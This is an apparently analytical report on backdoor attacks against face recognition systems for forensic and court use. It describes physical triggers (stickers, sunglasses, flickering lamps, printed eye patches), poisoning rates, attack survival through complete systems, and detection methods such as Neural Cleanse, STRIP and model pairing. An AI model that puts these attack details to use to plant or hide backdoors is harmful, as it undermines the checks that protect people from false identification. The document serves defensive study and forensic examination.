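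The trigger also has to be random because, as Christiano and colleagues note, planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose it. An attacker who designs a coloured patch chooses the trigger, but someone who wants to hide a particular burglar has to work with that burglar's face, so the game matches the flattening attack more closely than the patch attack.

An examiner could use the same idea, though without the guarantee, by running the disputed pair of images through a second extractor that someone else trained on different data. A large disagreement between the two extractors would be a reason to investigate, though uncompromised extractors can also disagree about a poor image.

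### What an expert can say after a clean test

An expert who has tested a model and found no backdoor can tell the court which tests they ran and how often those tests find particular kinds of backdoor, but cannot say that the model has none. A likelihood ratio can measure the weight of a clean result, as it does for a comparison score.

Suppose a test passes 95% of models without a backdoor and 10% of models with a coloured-patch backdoor. A clean result is then 9.5 times as probable for a model without a backdoor as for one with a coloured-patch backdoor. For a backdoor that meets the 2022 definition, both probabilities are practically 95%, so the ratio is about 1 and a clean result gives the court practically no evidence about whether the model has that kind of backdoor. The rank check would give a very large ratio for the plain flattening attack and a ratio of about 1 for the variant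 that restores the rank.

What an expert can rule out also depends on their access to the system. A face comparison with a threshold gives a yes-or-no answer about a pair of images, so the black-box theorem applies to it. If the vendor let the expert submit photographs but kept the weights secret, no feasible number of clean results could rule out a signature backdoor, assuming that one-way functions exist. An expert with the weights can rule out more, but no one has yet proved how much more for a deep face extractor.

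These theorems establish what an attacker could do, so a defence expert cannot use them as evidence that a backdoor is present. Whether anyone inserted one in a particular case depends on who trained the model, who could change the file afterwards and what they had to gain.

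## Tests on complete systems and with real objects

Researchers digitally pasted most of the triggers described so far into finished photographs. A burglar cannot edit the shop's recording, so they have to wear or carry the trigger in front of the camera. The trigger must still work after the detector and the alignment step have processed the picture. Some researchers have tested this with real objects, and others have run triggered photographs through complete systems.

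### Objects that people wore

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, took 3,205 phone pictures of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. In 2,670 of them, the volunteer wore one of seven ordinary objects. They labeled some of these pictures with a target's name and included them in the data used to fine-tune the last two layers of three face networks. The mislabeled pictures made up a quarter of the training images. The researchers repeated each attack with each of the ten people as the target.

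| Object | Success, VGG16 | Success, DenseNet | Success, ResNet50 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% | 90–98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90–99% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90–99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 94–98% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 94–100% |
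| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | 63–92% |

A network without a backdoor identified about 10% of the pictures as the target, as expected when the target is one of ten people. Only the earrings failed consistently. Wenger and colleagues attribute this to their position at the edge of the face, because the networks depend mostly on the centre. Poisoning more images did not solve the problem. At a poisoning rate of 40%, the earrings reached 80% success on VGG16, but clean accuracy fell to 75%. They reached 85% on DenseNet, but that network correctly identified only 63% of clean pictures.

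Networks trained on pictures with a digitally added object also responded when somebody wore the real one. An attacker may therefore not need to photograph anyone wearing the object, and could instead paste sunglasses onto existing photographs and buy a matching pair later.

These face classifiers could recognize only ten people, and the attacks required poisoning 15% to 25% of the training data, a far larger share than the digital patch needed in a feature extractor. The success rates are good evidence that a camera can capture a worn trigger well enough to activate a backdoor, but they reveal little about searches for people who weren't in the training data.

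### A trigger made of light

*Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used a flickering lamp as the trigger. Most phone cameras and webcams read their sensor one line at a time, so a lamp that switches on and off during the reading makes some lines bright and others dark. Lamps of different colours that flicker out of step produce coloured stripes. The flicker is too fast for people to see.

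Suppose the lamp flickers 1,000 times a second and the camera reads a new line every 20 microseconds. Each flicker lasts 1,000 microseconds, so the stripes repeat every 50 lines.

The attacker installs the lamp where the victim will register their face, so the stored photograph contains the stripes. Later, the attacker stands under a similar lamp and tries to pass as the victim. The attacker needs no access to the network or its training data. If the operator retrains the network on registered photographs, the network can learn to associate the stripes with the victim. Without retraining, the attack relies on the stripes making the embeddings of the two images more alike.

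The attack's highest success rate was 88% in simulation and 40% in physical tests with two phones, where the attacker had up to three attempts. Li and colleagues also tested the attack on two commercial systems, Baidu and one they call Clarify, and report that it was effective.

This attack would be hard to use against a police gallery, even if someone replaced the lamp in a custody suite. The spacing of the stripes depends on how fast the camera reads its lines, and a street camera may read them at a different speed. The number of stripes also depends on the distance to the camera. In the example, a face 500 lines tall has ten stripes across it, and a distant face 50 lines tall has one. The patterns would look quite different after alignment scaled both faces to the same size. At night, a long exposure would cover many flickers and average the stripes away. These difficulties follow from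 how the cameras work, and the phone tests did not measure them.

### A printed patch and an unaltered network

The printed mask pattern mentioned at the start of the report comes from Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*. They call the attack FIBA, short for Facial Identity Backdoor Attack, although it does not alter the network. The attack requires an accomplice who registers while wearing the pattern.

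The researchers first covered the same part of the face in 1,000 pairs of photographs of different people. Covering the eyes and nose made the pairs much more similar to an extractor, while covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. They therefore put the pattern over the eyes and adjusted it to maximise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x_i\oplus p),\,f(v\oplus p)\big)$$

Here *p* is the pattern, *v* is the accomplice's photograph, the *x<sub>i</sub>* are photographs of other people, *f* is an extractor and ⊕ means adding the pattern to a face. For the real-world tests, the calculation used 50 photographs and several public extractors at once to make the pattern more likely to work on an unknown network. It also varied the pattern's colour, position and sharpness to prepare it for printing and for real cameras.

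Five volunteers acted as accomplices and five others as attackers, which gave 25 pairs. The table gives results for five commercial services and three devices with liveness checks.

| System | Success with a digital pattern | Printed pattern, successes out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 100% | 24 |
| ArcSoft | 100% | 24 |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 14 |
| Tencent | 42.7% | 8 |
| Huawei | 18.6% | 2 |
| Hikvision device | – | 25 |
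| SenseTime device | – | 13 |
| MoreDian device | – | 5 |

For the five services, the results for printed patterns come from accomplices who also wore the pattern when they registered. On the devices, attackers could adjust the pattern up to three times. When they added an ordinary face mask, which hid most of the rest of their face, all 25 attempts succeeded on every device. The exact rates are uncertain because the sample is small and each person appears in five pairs. The differences between vendors are still too large to be chance, and success against one system is weak evidence of how another would perform.

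A custody photographer would presumably remove a patch over someone's eyes, so this attack is a greater threat to galleries in which people register themselves. Chen, Shen and colleagues also tested a pattern that has to match the accomplice's bare face, which is closer to the police problem. It worked 82% to 97% of the time on the extractor they had used to design it, and 0.2% to 85% of the time on other extractors. An attacker with a copy of the police software's network might therefore be able to match an ordinary custody photograph without a backdoor. However, at the match threshold used in some of the tests, as many as 1.5% of ordinary pairs of strangers counted as matches, which is far too many for a police search.

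### Through the detector and the liveness check

Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two liveness checks and five extractors into 20 complete systems. They tested 15 attack scenarios, and no system contained more than one backdoored network. They pasted the triggers into whole photographs before detection and calculated a survival rate:

$$\text{survival rate}=P_{\text{detected}}\times P_{\text{passed as live}}\times P_{\text{matched}}$$

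The first factor measures how well the detector finds triggered faces. The second is the share of detected faces that the liveness check accepts, and the third is the false match rate among pairs that passed both stages. With a small patch and a backdoored extractor, the product is 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978, or 19.8%.

A backdoor in the detector can cause a face generation attack, in which the detector reports a face where there is only a patterned square. It can also cause a landmark shift attack, in which the detector finds the real face but places the eyes, nose and mouth as if the head were tilted by 30 degrees. The alignment step then rotates the upright face out of position. The extractor was not trained on crops like this, so it often gives two strangers similar embeddings. A backdoor in the liveness check makes it accept a printed or replayed face that carries the trigger.

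The table gives results for one detector (MobileNetV1) and one extractor (MobileFaceNet). The liveness check is AENet in every column except the last, which uses MobileNetV2.

| Backdoored network | Trigger | Detected | Passed as live | Matched | Survival rate | Survival rate, other liveness check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, landmark shift | Patch | 99.5% | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 0.6% |
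| Detector, landmark shift | Wave | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% | 0.9% |
| Detector, face generation | Patch | 99.9% | 32.9% | 98.8% | 32.5% | 1.9% |
| Detector, face generation | Wave | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% | 73.5% |
| Liveness check | Patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 40.3% |
| Liveness check | Wave | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% | 79.9% |
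| Extractor | Patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| Extractor | Wave | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| None | Printed mask | 97.6% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% | 26.0% |

The landmark shift attack on the detector survives 93.4% of the time with a wave trigger, compared with 19.8% for the attack on the extractor with a patch. Much of this gap comes from the different triggers, so it overstates how much better a target the detector is. With a patch, the rates are 29.4% for the detector and 19.8% for the extractor. With a wave, they are 93.4% and 71.3%.

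The detector's advantage also depends on the liveness check. With the other liveness check, the landmark shift attack with a wave survived only 0.7% to 1.0% of the time across the five extractors paired with this detector. The extractor patch's survival rate stayed near 20%.

Some of the matches have little to do with a backdoor. In the rows for the liveness check, the clean extractor matched 89.6% of pairs in which both faces carried the wave. A backdoor in the extractor raised this only to 95.3%. The wave alone seems to hide much of what this extractor uses to tell people apart. The effect of a backdoor is clearer with the small patch. A clean extractor matched 2.9% of patched pairs, and a backdoored one matched 97.8%.

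The formula includes only one pass through the detector and the liveness check, so it describes an attacker whose accomplice is already on file. If both photographs had to pass, and their chances of passing were independent, the patch's rate would fall from 19.8% to about 4%.

### A search without a liveness check

The liveness check stops about four out of five faces with the small patch. A search of stored footage may well have no such check. Without it, the patch's survival rate would be

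$$0.990\times0.978\approx0.97$$

This 97% is calculated from the published table rather than measured. The calculation assumes that the faces the liveness check rejected would have matched as often as those it accepted. That is plausible, since the same kind of backdoor matched 100% of patched pairs when the researchers tested the extractor alone. The calculation also assumes that the gallery already contains a photograph with the trigger, that the patch looks as clear in the footage as in a digital copy, and that the police use a match threshold similar to the researchers'. A clean extractor falsely matched 2.9% of patched pairs, which suggests the researchers' threshold was loose by police standards.

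The same arithmetic gives about 96% for the landmark shift attack with a wave and 83% with a patch. An attacker limited to a small patch would then do better to target the extractor. A backdoor in the liveness check would have no effect.

An image quality check might replace some of the lost protection, but the evidence is poor. When Le Roux and colleagues added one before the liveness check, it accepted 90.3% of faces with the patch, which suggests that a quality check would let most patched faces through. The survival rate also rose from 19.8% to 51.3%. An extra filter cannot make more of the same faces pass a later check, so something else must have differed between the two tests.

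A detector backdoor might be more useful for avoiding a match. If the trigger tilted the burglar's face during alignment, the embedding could be far from that of the burglar's ordinary custody photograph, which would not need a trigger. Le Roux and colleagues did not test this. An operator who looked at the aligned crop would probably notice the tilt and could correct it by hand.

### Paper triggers in front of a webcam

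Le Roux and colleagues also printed their detector triggers on white paper and held them up to a webcam. The face generation attack survived more than 95% of the time when the accomplice and the attacker used the same pattern. This attack makes the system compare two pictures of a printed pattern, so a police operator would see at once that the candidate was not a face. The landmark shift attack was less reliable, with the landmarks flickering between their correct and shifted positions. The researchers did not calculate a survival rate for it.

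For the extractor, they used a beige sticky note as the trigger. They photographed a hand-held note 20 times from different angles and pasted the pictures onto training faces. The backdoor worked on 100% of digital test pairs. They then built a complete system around the extractor and photographed ten people holding a real note, in nine sessions over two days.

About 70% of attacks survived when both photographs came from the same day, compared with about 20% when they came from different days. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting. With only a little over 50 pairs per day, the true same-day rate could easily be 55% or 80%.

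The lower figure is more relevant to police work, because a custody photograph and a crime scene recording almost always come from different days and cameras. But the system included a liveness check, and the paper does not separate the faces that the check rejected from those that failed to match. Without the check, the attack might succeed more than 20% of the time.

The attack also failed when a hand covered two or more of the note's sides, when someone crossed the note out or drew a large circle on it, and when squeezing the note made the lighting on its surface uneven. The backdoor seems to depend on clean edges and a large area of plain beige.

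### What surveillance footage would do to a trigger

A trigger in surveillance footage may be blurred, dark or partly hidden. *Trembling triggers*, cited in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021), explores how sensitive backdoors in face recognition are to such changes in the trigger. Other researchers have tested a few of these changes with phones, a webcam and access devices.

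Chen, Shen and colleagues tested their printed pattern under light ranging from extremely dark to overly bright, and it succeeded more than 95% of the time. It succeeded more than 85% of the time with the camera up to 20 degrees to either side. Both tests used ArcSoft, one of the two services most vulnerable to the pattern, so the pattern may work less consistently on other systems. Wenger and colleagues report that their worn objects still worked after they added image artefacts like those introduced by camera processing.

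Covering part of the face can help or hinder the attacker. A hand over the edges of the sticky note stopped that attack, while a face mask worn below the printed pattern made the attack using that pattern more successful. A scarf that left the trigger visible might therefore help the attacker, especially if the trigger was near the eyes.

The effects of distance have to be inferred. The extractor patch is a grid of 15 by 15 random colours on a face 112 pixels wide. If a street camera records the face at only 28 pixels wide, the patch shrinks to about four pixels on each side, and each pixel averages around 16 colours. Enlarging the picture afterwards cannot restore the grid. Dark sunglasses would lose much less detail because they are a large shape of nearly uniform colour.

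Compression probably favours the same kind of trigger. Video formats tend to discard fine detail first and usually store colour more coarsely than brightness, so they would damage a small multicoloured patch more than a pair of glasses. At night, many security cameras switch to infrared and record in shades of grey. A backdoor that depends on the colour beige might then miss its trigger, or might respond to any pale rectangle.

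The sharp custody photograph also makes an all-to-one attack harder, because the trigger has to produce similar embeddings in a clear picture and a poor one. An attacker who expects this could add blurred, dark and compressed copies of the trigger to the poisoned training images. The sticky-note backdoor relied on similar preparation for different angles, but it still mostly failed from one day to the next.

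## Tests of methods that find or remove a backdoor

An examiner who suspects a backdoor usually does not know what the trigger looks like. Researchers have proposed many ways to search for the trigger, or to weaken the backdoor without finding it. Each method requires the vendor to provide the training data, the weights, or at least permission to submit photographs and read the output. In *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) compared ten earlier methods by the access they require. Eight need the weights, and none had a published test on open-set recognition, which police searches use.

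### Access to the training data, the weights or the outputs

An examiner who has the training data can look for photographs that don't belong with the others under the same name. Two methods from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, use the features that the trained network computes, so the examiner also needs the network's weights. Activation clustering splits the photographs under each name into two groups and checks whether one group looks out of place. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the features under a name vary most, then discards the photographs farthest from the average along that direction.

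Suppose a folder contains 90 genuine photographs of the target and ten of other people with the trigger. Along the main direction, the genuine photographs lie near 0 and the poisoned ones near 1, so the average is about 0.1. The squared distance from the average is about 0.01 for a genuine photograph and 0.81 for a poisoned one, so the method discards the ten poisoned ones. The method would fail if most of the folder were poisoned, as in the all-to-one attack described earlier. With 2,900 poisoned photographs under one name, the target's own few dozen photographs would be the outliers.

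An examiner who has the model's weights but not its training data can try to reconstruct the trigger. For each name on a classifier's list, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that name to everybody. Most names need a large patch, because it has to outweigh the rest of the face. If 999 names need patches of around 400 pixels and one needs only 40, that name is probably the attacker's target, and the small patch approximates the trigger. The defender can then retrain the model on correctly labelled photographs that carry the patch, which teaches it to ignore the trigger. Wahida and colleagues object that the method assumes the trigger is small and appears in a consistent place, which is not true of many natural-looking triggers.

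Fine-pruning removes a backdoor without reconstructing the trigger. The neurons behind a backdoor often activate independently of those that process ordinary images, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme. To exploit this, the defender runs clean images through the network, deletes the neurons that stay inactive, and retrains it briefly to recover any lost accuracy.

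STRIP needs only the model's outputs and some clean photographs. It blends the suspect photograph with many others, one at a time, and records how the model's answers vary. Blending obscures an ordinary face, so the model becomes unsure whom it shows. A strong trigger often survives, and the model keeps giving the target's name. STRIP measures this uncertainty by the entropy of the answers:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

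Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model gives to name *i*. An even split between four names has an entropy of 2 bits, while 99% on one name and 1% on another has an entropy of 0.08 bits. Unusually low entropy suggests a backdoor. A backdoor that responds only to one impostor's face would probably escape detection, because blending also obscures that face.

### Why an extractor is harder to test

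Neural Cleanse and STRIP both need a model that chooses from a fixed list of identities, but a face recognition extractor outputs an embedding. A vendor could hand over the classifier used during training, if it had been kept, but Neural Cleanse would then have to run about 85,000 searches for a dataset like MS1MV2, one for each identity. To find a one-to-one backdoor, it might have to try every possible impostor with every possible victim, or about 7.2 billion pairs. Unnervik and colleagues consider a related method impractical beyond a few thousand identities for this reason.

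Without that classifier, an examiner could search for a patch that makes strangers' embeddings similar. But the printed mask pattern described earlier has the same effect on clean extractors, so finding such a patch would not prove that anyone had tampered with the model. The examiner would first have to measure how small these patches can be in clean extractors.

Methods that use the training data are less affected, since the training photographs are still labelled with names. However, a commercial vendor is unlikely to give a defence expert millions of these photographs.

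### Recovering a hat or a pair of sunglasses

*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* adapts trigger reconstruction to objects that people can wear. For each name *t*, the method first computes a pattern *v* that makes clean photographs look like *t* to the model *f*:

$$\min_v\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[L(t,f(x+v))+\lambda_1\,TV(v)+\lambda_2\lVert v\rVert_1\big]$$

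The first term, averaged over clean photographs *x*, is large when the model doesn't output *t*. The second penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and the third penalises the overall size of the pattern. The two λs weight these penalties.

The resulting pattern may not look like a real object, so the method compares it with pictures of 50 hats, sunglasses, bow ties, masks and false moustaches, and finds the position and size at which each best matches the pattern. It then pastes each object onto clean photographs and ranks the objects by how often the model outputs *t*.

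The researchers tested this method on 50 backdoored classifiers, each with a different accessory as its trigger. The examiner's pictures resembled the attacker's objects but were not identical to them. An object of the right type and colour was among the method's top five candidates in 74% of cases, compared with 56% for trying every object in many positions. After the researchers added 101 irrelevant objects to the collection, these figures fell to 68% and 38%. When the trigger was two objects worn together, the method found the right combination in only 20% of cases, but the combinations it did find still fooled the classifiers 89% of the time on average.

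The method was much worse at deciding whether a classifier had a backdoor. At one setting, it flagged 94% of backdoored classifiers but also 50% of clean ones. The paper attributes these false alarms to backdoors that the clean classifiers had acquired by accident. That may be right, but the test included only ten clean classifiers at a time, and their feature layers differed in size from the original design, so the clean and backdoored groups are not fully comparable.

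The method needs the weights and about 200 clean photographs, but no clean model. All the tests used classifiers with a fixed list of people, and the examiner's collection always included the type of accessory the attacker had chosen. None of the tests involved an attacker who knew what was in the collection and picked something else.

### Asking vision-language models to look for triggers

Wahida and colleagues tested TrueBiometric, a defence that needs no access to the recognition model. It sends each photograph to five general-purpose AI models that can describe pictures, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It prompts them to look for signs of tampering, such as stickers, unnatural makeup or accessories that look digitally inserted. If at least three models flag a photograph as suspicious, TrueBiometric treats it as poisoned.

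The researchers tested 100 images from each of three collections, two of which contained faces. The vote caught all 27 poisoned face images, but it also flagged six of the 173 clean ones (3.5%), so the abstract's claim of 100% accuracy does not hold for detection. With only 27 poisoned faces, the true detection rate could be as low as about 90%. The vote was also less accurate than GPT-4.1 alone, which made no mistakes on either face collection. Another voting model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrongly flagged 48% of the clean photographs in one of them.

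Checking MS1MV2 this way would take about 29 million queries. At the same false alarm rate, the vote would flag about 200,000 clean photographs. In the experiment, the researchers had to read the models' replies by hand.

TrueBiometric then tries to repair the flagged photographs by changing their pixels until a classifier gives the correct name. That classifier must have been trained only on clean data, although according to the paper the defender has no verified clean dataset. The repair also requires the correct name. The label provides it during training, but that label is false in a poison-label attack, and police running a search are still trying to find out the name.

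The reported repair rate of 100% is weak evidence that the trigger is gone. The method changes pixels until the classifier gives a chosen name, which is also how an attacker makes an adversarial example, and this can work with the trigger still in place. On one face collection, the method could change any pixel by up to two thirds of the full brightness range.

The tests used two existing attacks, neither of which was designed to fool the vision-language models. Those models might well detect nothing unnatural in an image of a burglar wearing real sunglasses. Zelenkova and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, had earlier trained their own detector of poisoned images and added random noise to the images it flagged. That reduced the attack success rate to 20% or less and lowered accuracy by up to 2.4%.

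### Comparing two extractors on the same photograph

Unnervik and colleagues designed their own method, model pairing, for open-set recognition. It gives the same photograph to two extractors and checks whether they agree about the face. The two embeddings are not directly comparable, because each extractor arranges faces in its own way. However, a simple linear formula can translate one arrangement into the other fairly well:

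$$e_{\text{translated}}=W\,e_{\text{probe}}+c$$

The researchers fitted the matrix *W* and the vector *c* in seconds on about 13,000 unlabelled photographs. They then measured the cosine similarity between the translated embedding and the other extractor's embedding. If a trigger makes one extractor place an impostor near the victim while the other still places the impostor normally, the similarity is low and the pair raises an alarm.

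The test covered 29 backdoored copies of FaceNet, each with its own impostor and victim. The trigger was either a large checkerboard or a small square. The partner was a clean FaceNet, a FaceNet with a different backdoor, or InsightFace, a public model with a different design and training data. The table gives the share of triggered photographs that the pair missed at two settings. The ranges cover both directions of translation.

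| Partner | Large trigger, 1% false alarms | Large trigger, 5% false alarms | Small trigger, 1% false alarms | Small trigger, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean FaceNet | 0.6–1.5% | 0.0% | 11.1–13.2% | 4.2–4.4% |
| FaceNet with another backdoor | 31.2% | 2.0% | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| InsightFace | 36.6–49.3% | 1.9–12.8% | 32.4–33.2% | 4.9–6.6% |

At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the pairs missed between 14% and 91% of triggered photographs. Even a 1% false alarm rate would be inconvenient for the Police National Database, where 25,000 searches a month would produce 250 false alarms, and possibly more with poor surveillance stills.

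Those false alarm rates apply to ordinary photographs, but a patch on the face can also make two clean extractors disagree. In one arrangement of FaceNet and InsightFace, at the 1% setting, the pair raised an alarm on 50.7% of photographs with the checkerboard when FaceNet had the backdoor and on 2.0% when it was clean. An alarm was about 25 times as likely with the backdoor as without it. At the 5% setting, the figures were 87.2% and 26.9%, so an alarm was only about three times as likely. The 5% setting catches more backdoors, but each alarm is much weaker evidence of one.

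An examiner needs the embeddings and some clean photographs for this method, but not the weights or the training data, so it can't be used if the vendor reveals only match scores. Le Roux and colleagues write that at least one of the two extractors must be known to be clean, but the results for two FaceNets with different backdoors contradict that. If both extractors had the same backdoor, they would make the same mistake and agree. Unnervik and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test an attacker who tries to plant the same backdoor in both. They argue that corrupting two independent suppliers would be difficult, but two honest suppliers could acquire the same backdoor by training on the same poisoned dataset.

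The experiments covered only one-to-one backdoors, though Le Roux and colleagues expect the method to work on all-to-one backdoors too. The flattening attack should also cause disagreement, at least in the idealised three-dimensional example given earlier. In that example, the similarity between a person's altered and original embeddings is 0.17 for the hidden person and 0.71 for someone merged with another person. Pairing would therefore probably detect hiding more easily than merging.

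### Removing the names that a network learns fastest

Le Roux and colleagues tried to stop an extractor from learning a backdoor. They noticed that a network trained from scratch usually learns to group triggered faces before it learns to recognise real people, presumably because a patch is simpler than a face. Their defence, Early Identity Pruning, keeps a running accuracy score for each name in the training set. After every 500 batches, it deletes the name with the highest score, stopping once it has deleted ten.

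In tests on five extractor designs, the defence deleted the poisoned name early in training, and the network then lost the backdoor. The attack success rate was zero after batch 3,000. Accuracy on ordinary faces remained similar to that of a normally trained model.

If one name is poisoned, nine of the ten deletions are false alarms. Losing nine names matters little in a dataset of 85,000 people, where they make up about 0.01%, but with so many false alarms, a deletion is poor evidence against whoever supplied the photographs. The method works without clean data or a clean model, but it requires control of the training, so it cannot help an examiner who receives a finished extractor.

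The researchers report no test against an attacker who knows about the defence. Such an attacker could spread the poisoned photographs across more than ten names, for instance by shuffling the labels as in the master-face experiments. The defence might also fail during fine-tuning, because a network that already recognises most of the people in the dataset has high scores for many names from the start.

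### What TrojAI found about unfamiliar models

Most of these tests used backdoors that the method's own designers had chosen. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, set up more independent tests through its TrojAI programme. From 2020, research teams submitted detectors to TrojAI challenges, and evaluators, including the standards institute NIST, ran the detectors on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The challenges began with image classification and expanded to text, object detection, malware analysis and large language models. The programme focused on finished models because buyers often cannot see the training data.

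Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, as arguably the most successful in the competition, particularly as models grew larger, though it required a lot of computation. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model, was faster, but in large, complex models the traces of a backdoor became too faint. It worked best on small models when the examiner had a set of reference models to compare them with. Someone examining a commercial face extractor may have no such set, since the vendor may never have released another model of the same design.

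Detectors that worked on one kind of model often failed on another, and adapting them took significant work. None of the challenges named in the report's history of the programme involved face recognition, so their detection rates cannot be applied to a police extractor.

The programme also found that models can develop "natural trojans", weaknesses learned from accidental patterns in the training data. A classifier might associate cows with grass, for example, which an attacker could exploit. This makes the explanation of the false alarms in the accessories experiment more plausible. A positive result may therefore show that a model has a dangerous weakness, but not that anybody planted it. The origin of the weakness is very important to a vendor accused of tampering, though it may make little difference to a defendant whose disputed match depends on it.

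From 2022, TrojAI also worked on removing backdoors, and in 2024 it held challenges on removal. This work reduced the threat, but Reese and colleagues still call it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's ordinary performance. A vendor that says it has cleaned a backdoored model should therefore expect questions about how it tested the new version.

### What a test result is worth when backdoors are rare

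Nobody knows how many face recognition models contain backdoors. Suppose one in 1,000 does, and an examiner tests 100,000 models with a detector that, like the accessory search, flags 94% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones.

| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models with a backdoor | 94 | 6 |
| 99,900 clean models | 49,950 | 49,950 |

Only 94 of the 50,044 positive results are correct, or about one in 530. A positive result is weak evidence of a backdoor because it is only 1.9 times as probable for a backdoored model as for a clean one. A negative result is stronger evidence, since it reduces the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,300.

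If the false alarm rate were 1%, there would be 999 false positives, and about one positive result in 12 would be correct. A positive result would be more likely right than wrong only if the rate were below about 0.1%. A laboratory would need to test roughly 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to show that a detector's rate was that low. If it tested ten without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

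The starting probability can be much higher in a particular case. Suppose the software matches two people who look nothing alike but are wearing the same unusual glasses, and the examiner puts the chance of a backdoor at one in ten before testing. A positive result from the detector with a 50% false-alarm rate raises this to only 17%, but one from the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate raises it to 91%.

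As with the clean tests discussed earlier, a negative result is evidence only against the kinds of backdoor that the detector can find. If the accessory search found nothing, that would be some evidence against a backdoor triggered by a hat, but almost none against the flattening attack.

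## Examining a suspect model as evidence

An examiner in a criminal case has to test the model for backdoors and also connect it to a particular match, by showing which version of the software produced the match and how that version treats the disputed photographs. The closest experiment to this task on face recognition is in *AI Forensics*, Scamardo's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino from the academic year 2025/26. Scamardo planted a backdoor in a face extractor and examined the model with three checks: a fingerprint of the weights, a measure of how far the trigger moves a face in the extractor's output, and a heat map of the parts of the picture that influence the output.

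### The Turin experiment

Scamardo fine-tuned FaceNet on 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a public dataset labelled by race and gender. He pasted a high-contrast 20 × 20 pixel square in the same place on 500 of them and left the rest unchanged. He then trained the network to move the 500 altered photographs towards one chosen region of the embedding space.

He then took 500 photographs that the network had not trained on and computed each embedding twice, without the square and with it. The distance between the two is the embedding shift:

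$$\Delta=\lVert f(x)-f(x_{\text{trigger}})\rVert$$

The shift was 0.1018 in the original model and 1.4978 in the altered one, almost 15 times as large. FaceNet's embeddings all have length 1, so a distance *d* corresponds to a cosine similarity of

$$1-\frac{d^2}{2}$$

A photograph and its copy with the square therefore had a similarity of about 0.99 in the original model and about −0.12 in the altered one. Two photographs picked at random from the test set were 1.3471 apart on average in the original model, a similarity of about 0.09. The square thus made the altered model score two copies of one photograph as less similar than photographs of two different people typically are.

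That would cause a missed match if only one photograph contained the square. The figures do not show whether it would also cause a false match. Scamardo writes that the triggered faces moved towards the target region, but his tables do not give their distance from it. He could not count false matches because FairFace does not identify the people in its photographs.

In an example from Unnervik and colleagues, a photograph of Bruce Lee with a checkerboard on it was 0.87 from his ordinary photograph and 0.19 from one of Rowan Atkinson. At a threshold of 0.25, the system would fail to match the photograph to Lee and would match it to Atkinson. Scamardo measured only the distance between triggered and ordinary photographs of the same person. He could have come closer to measuring the distance to other people by comparing the 500 triggered photographs with each other. This would hardly require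 names, because the dataset is made up mostly of different people.

The missing names also weaken the thesis's claim that the altered model performs normally on ordinary photographs, because Scamardo reports no error rates for it. He also altered only one model, and one successful attempt is a poor guide to the next. When Unnervik and colleagues trained many copies of FaceNet with a small square as the trigger, the attack success rate averaged 39%, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points.

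### What a different hash proves

A SHA-256 hash is a string of 64 characters calculated from a file. Changing a single weight in a model's file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Scamardo hashed the model's weights before and after the attack, and the hashes differed.

The hashes could hardly have matched, since even legitimate fine-tuning or rounding the weights to make the software faster changes the hash. A different hash proves that the weights changed, but not who changed them or whether they meant harm. A useful control would have been another copy of FaceNet, fine-tuned on the same photographs without the square. Its hash would also have changed, but the square would presumably have moved its embeddings very little.

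If the model that produced a disputed match has the same hash that the police recorded on delivery, nobody altered its weights in between. The vendor could still have delivered a model with a backdoor from poisoned training data. A hash of the extractor's weights also does not cover the face detector, the threshold or the gallery, so someone could have changed those without changing the hash.

An examiner who has both versions can also subtract one set of weights from the other. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists this among the techniques available to somebody with full access to a model. If only the last layer had changed, that would fit the flattening attack described earlier and routine fine-tuning equally well.

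### What a large shift proves

Another experiment in the thesis shows that a large shift can occur without a backdoor. Scamardo made adversarial examples for the original FaceNet by slightly changing each pixel in the direction that moved the embedding most. At the largest change he tested, the average shift was 0.45, but 1% of the photographs shifted by more than 1.389 and one shifted by 1.596, which is farther than the square shifted faces in the altered model.

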